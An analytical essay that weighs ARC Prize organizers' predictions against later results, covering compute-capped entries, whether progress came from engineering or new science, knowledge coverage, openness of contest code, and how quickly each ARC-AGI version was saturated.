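The most impressive of the organizers' conclusions is their forecast about computing, which they based on the near tie between capped and uncapped entries in November 2024. o3's expensive run seemed to refute it a month later, but the 2026 winners proved it right.

The forecast about ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge because outsiders don't know what went into training GPT-6 Astra. The model's 62.7% score, which ARC Prize measured in September, could reflect new ideas or heavier use of existing ones. The rise to 99.9% with the provider adapter probably didn't require a new idea, since OpenAI already used the same kind of memory software in its products.

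### Engineering or science?

In its post on the 2025 results, ARC Prize argued that reaching the Grand Prize score of 85% at any cost was now mainly an engineering problem, while doing so cheaply still depended on science and ideas. Chollet and colleagues used stronger wording in their 2025 report, which says that closing the efficiency gap depends on "fundamental science and new ideas". The best uncapped score at the time was about 54%.

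The claim about accuracy held up well. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, less than a month after the report came out. Google may have used new science, but the speed suggests that a long wait for it wasn't necessary.

The claim about efficiency seems to have held up much worse. By the time the 2026 contest closed, less than ten months after the report, four entries under the compute cap had passed 85%. The report gave no date for finding the missing science, so this doesn't strictly refute the claim, but either researchers found that science very quickly or the problem didn't need it.

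The best evidence for new science is the 76-million-parameter model, which was built without a downloaded language model. But its reported score is well under half of Chen's. The winners may also have had new ideas, and other researchers can look for them because the code is open.

Thang and Phuong's work is the best evidence that engineering was enough. They more than doubled the 2025 winning score, and much of the work was trial and error. They checked each version with a quick test on four tasks before a full run, but over 49 runs the test's scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with the real ones. None of their changes, such as better scheduling and program checks, looks like fundamental science. However, their best score was 56.67%, so the engineering we know about fell 28 points short of the target.

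The remaining explanation is that open-weight models already contained knowledge from training that someone else had paid for. Without the time limit, the original Qwen3.8-27B had already scored about as high as Thang and Phuong's improved version did on the contest machine, so their engineering mostly made an existing ability fit within the time limit.

For these documented entries, engineering and borrowed knowledge together are a sufficient explanation. Whether they also explain the scores above 85% is still open.

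The answer also depends on what "efficiency" means. ARC Prize's leaderboard page calls the relationship between cost per task and performance "a key measure of efficiency". Capped entries closed the gap by that measure. Chollet's definition of intelligence, however, concerns efficient learning. Vakde argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated for data efficiency, if we exclude language models and methods that use large amounts of synthetic data. His own small network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The organizers may therefore still be right that the science of efficient learning is missing, though the Grand Prize never measured how efficiently entries learned.

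### Does a model have to know the subject already?

In the 2025 report, Chollet and colleagues also give two conditions under which AI can reliably automate a type of task "with no new science needed". The model's training data must cover the relevant knowledge, and there must be a way to check the answer. They cite that year's results in mathematics and programming contests, which meet both conditions. They say knowledge does not limit human reasoning in the same way. That seems overstated, since people also reason better about subjects they know.

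From this, the organizers predicted steady progress over the next 12 to 24 months, including early scientific discoveries in well-covered fields. They wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

Mathematics, with its huge literature and checkable proofs, was a likely place for the prediction to come true, and the results went far beyond "early". OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. According to the news report *ARC Prize 2026*, the organizers now point to OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

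The organizers interpret these proofs as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through problems once people have formalized them. The need for people to formalize problems first is a real limit, since Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859 and the AI only had to prove it. But "exhaustively" understates the achievement, because there are far too many possible proofs to try them all, and finding one takes good judgment about which ideas to pursue. The "science fiction" remark now looks too confident, although it is vague enough that the organizers could still defend it.

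Results on ARC-AGI-3 at first seemed to confirm the link between reasoning and knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a research problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on simple games with unfamiliar rules. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. This is evidence against a strict version of the theory, because the hidden games have different mechanics from the public ones. However, OpenAI could have trained the model on many similar games.

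Thang and Phuong's puzzle generator provides a more direct test, because its puzzles don't look much like ARC tasks. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt, their fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B solved 10 of 45 public evaluation inputs kept out of its training, but only 5 of 73 inputs from generated puzzles. The gap may be due to unfamiliarity, but it may also be due to size, because the generated grids are often much larger and many attempts ran out of tokens. On a separate group of 30 generated tasks, a later version of the model solved one at the 32,000-token limit and five when the limit doubled. Nobody has reported whether people can solve these puzzles either.

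A deeper problem is that no one has measured "knowledge coverage" separately from success. ARC Prize's post describes coverage as a property of the model, while the report describes it as a property of the training data. If coverage means whatever a model turns out to know, every success confirms the theory. The report's version can be tested, but only by someone who can search the training data, and for a commercial model that is usually only the company that built it.

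### Did the prize produce open research and new ideas?

ARC Prize aimed to get more people working on new ideas and to make the results public. Larger prizes didn't immediately attract many more people. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, and the 2024 contest offered 55 times as much but drew only 57% more teams. The large increase in teams came in 2026.

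The record on openness is better. NVARC built on the ARChitects' published program, and both Thang and Phuong and Case and Danger built on NVARC's. Public code also let Banwait run The Duck, Tufa Labs' game-playing program, against his own on the same type of GPU. He noted that The Duck made four passes through each game while his program made one, a difference that would be hard to spot from a leaderboard.

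In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC scores in the documents that accompany their models. These reports show that the benchmark had become influential, but they did little for open research, because a company can publish a score without publishing its method.

It is harder to credit the prize with new ideas. In December 2024, ARC Prize said it had helped cause a "massive vibe shift" away from faith in scaling, citing DeepMind's AlphaProof and OpenAI's o1 as examples. But the contest had opened only in June, one month before AlphaProof appeared and three months before o1, so it can hardly have prompted either system. Test-time training was also older than the prize, though the contest made it much better known. The Tiny Recursive Model is a stronger example because it was new and later entrants used it, although it added little to their scores.

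### A target that moves

Each time AI systems did well on one version of the benchmark, the organizers had already released a harder one or were preparing one. A skeptic could object that the organizers keep raising the standard so that AI never gets credit for meeting it.

Part of this complaint doesn't fit the dates. ARC Prize announced its plan for ARC-AGI-2 two weeks before o3's results, citing flaws in the old test. It also said before the 2026 contest opened that ARC-AGI-2 was in its final year. But the complaint is partly fair when it comes to contest entrants, because the target stayed at 85% in 2025 while the puzzles became much harder, and nobody got another official chance to reach it on ARC-AGI-1.

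The organizers' main reply is that they move the target deliberately. Chollet's position is that AGI will have been reached when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. When the team previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, The Decoder quoted the team on the difference between humans and machines: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

On this view, what matters is how long each new test lasts.

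| Version | Released | Uncapped score near or above 85% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | o3, 87.5%, December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with its provider adapter, 99.9%, September 2026 | 5 months |

With the standard harness, the best reported score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 81.2% in December. The shrinking intervals suggest that useful tests are getting harder to make, as one would expect from Chollet's definition if AGI were getting closer. The intervals may also have shrunk because companies gave the later versions attention from the start.

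*ARC Prize 2026* describes ARC-AGI-2 as "effectively saturated" and gives the first quarter of 2027 as the foundation's target for launching ARC-AGI-4. The new benchmark will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas.

Such a test may not fit Chollet's definition. The earlier versions used puzzles and games that members of the public could solve without training, but original ideas are rare among people too. If most people fail ARC-AGI-4, a low AI score will no longer show a gap between machines and ordinary humans.
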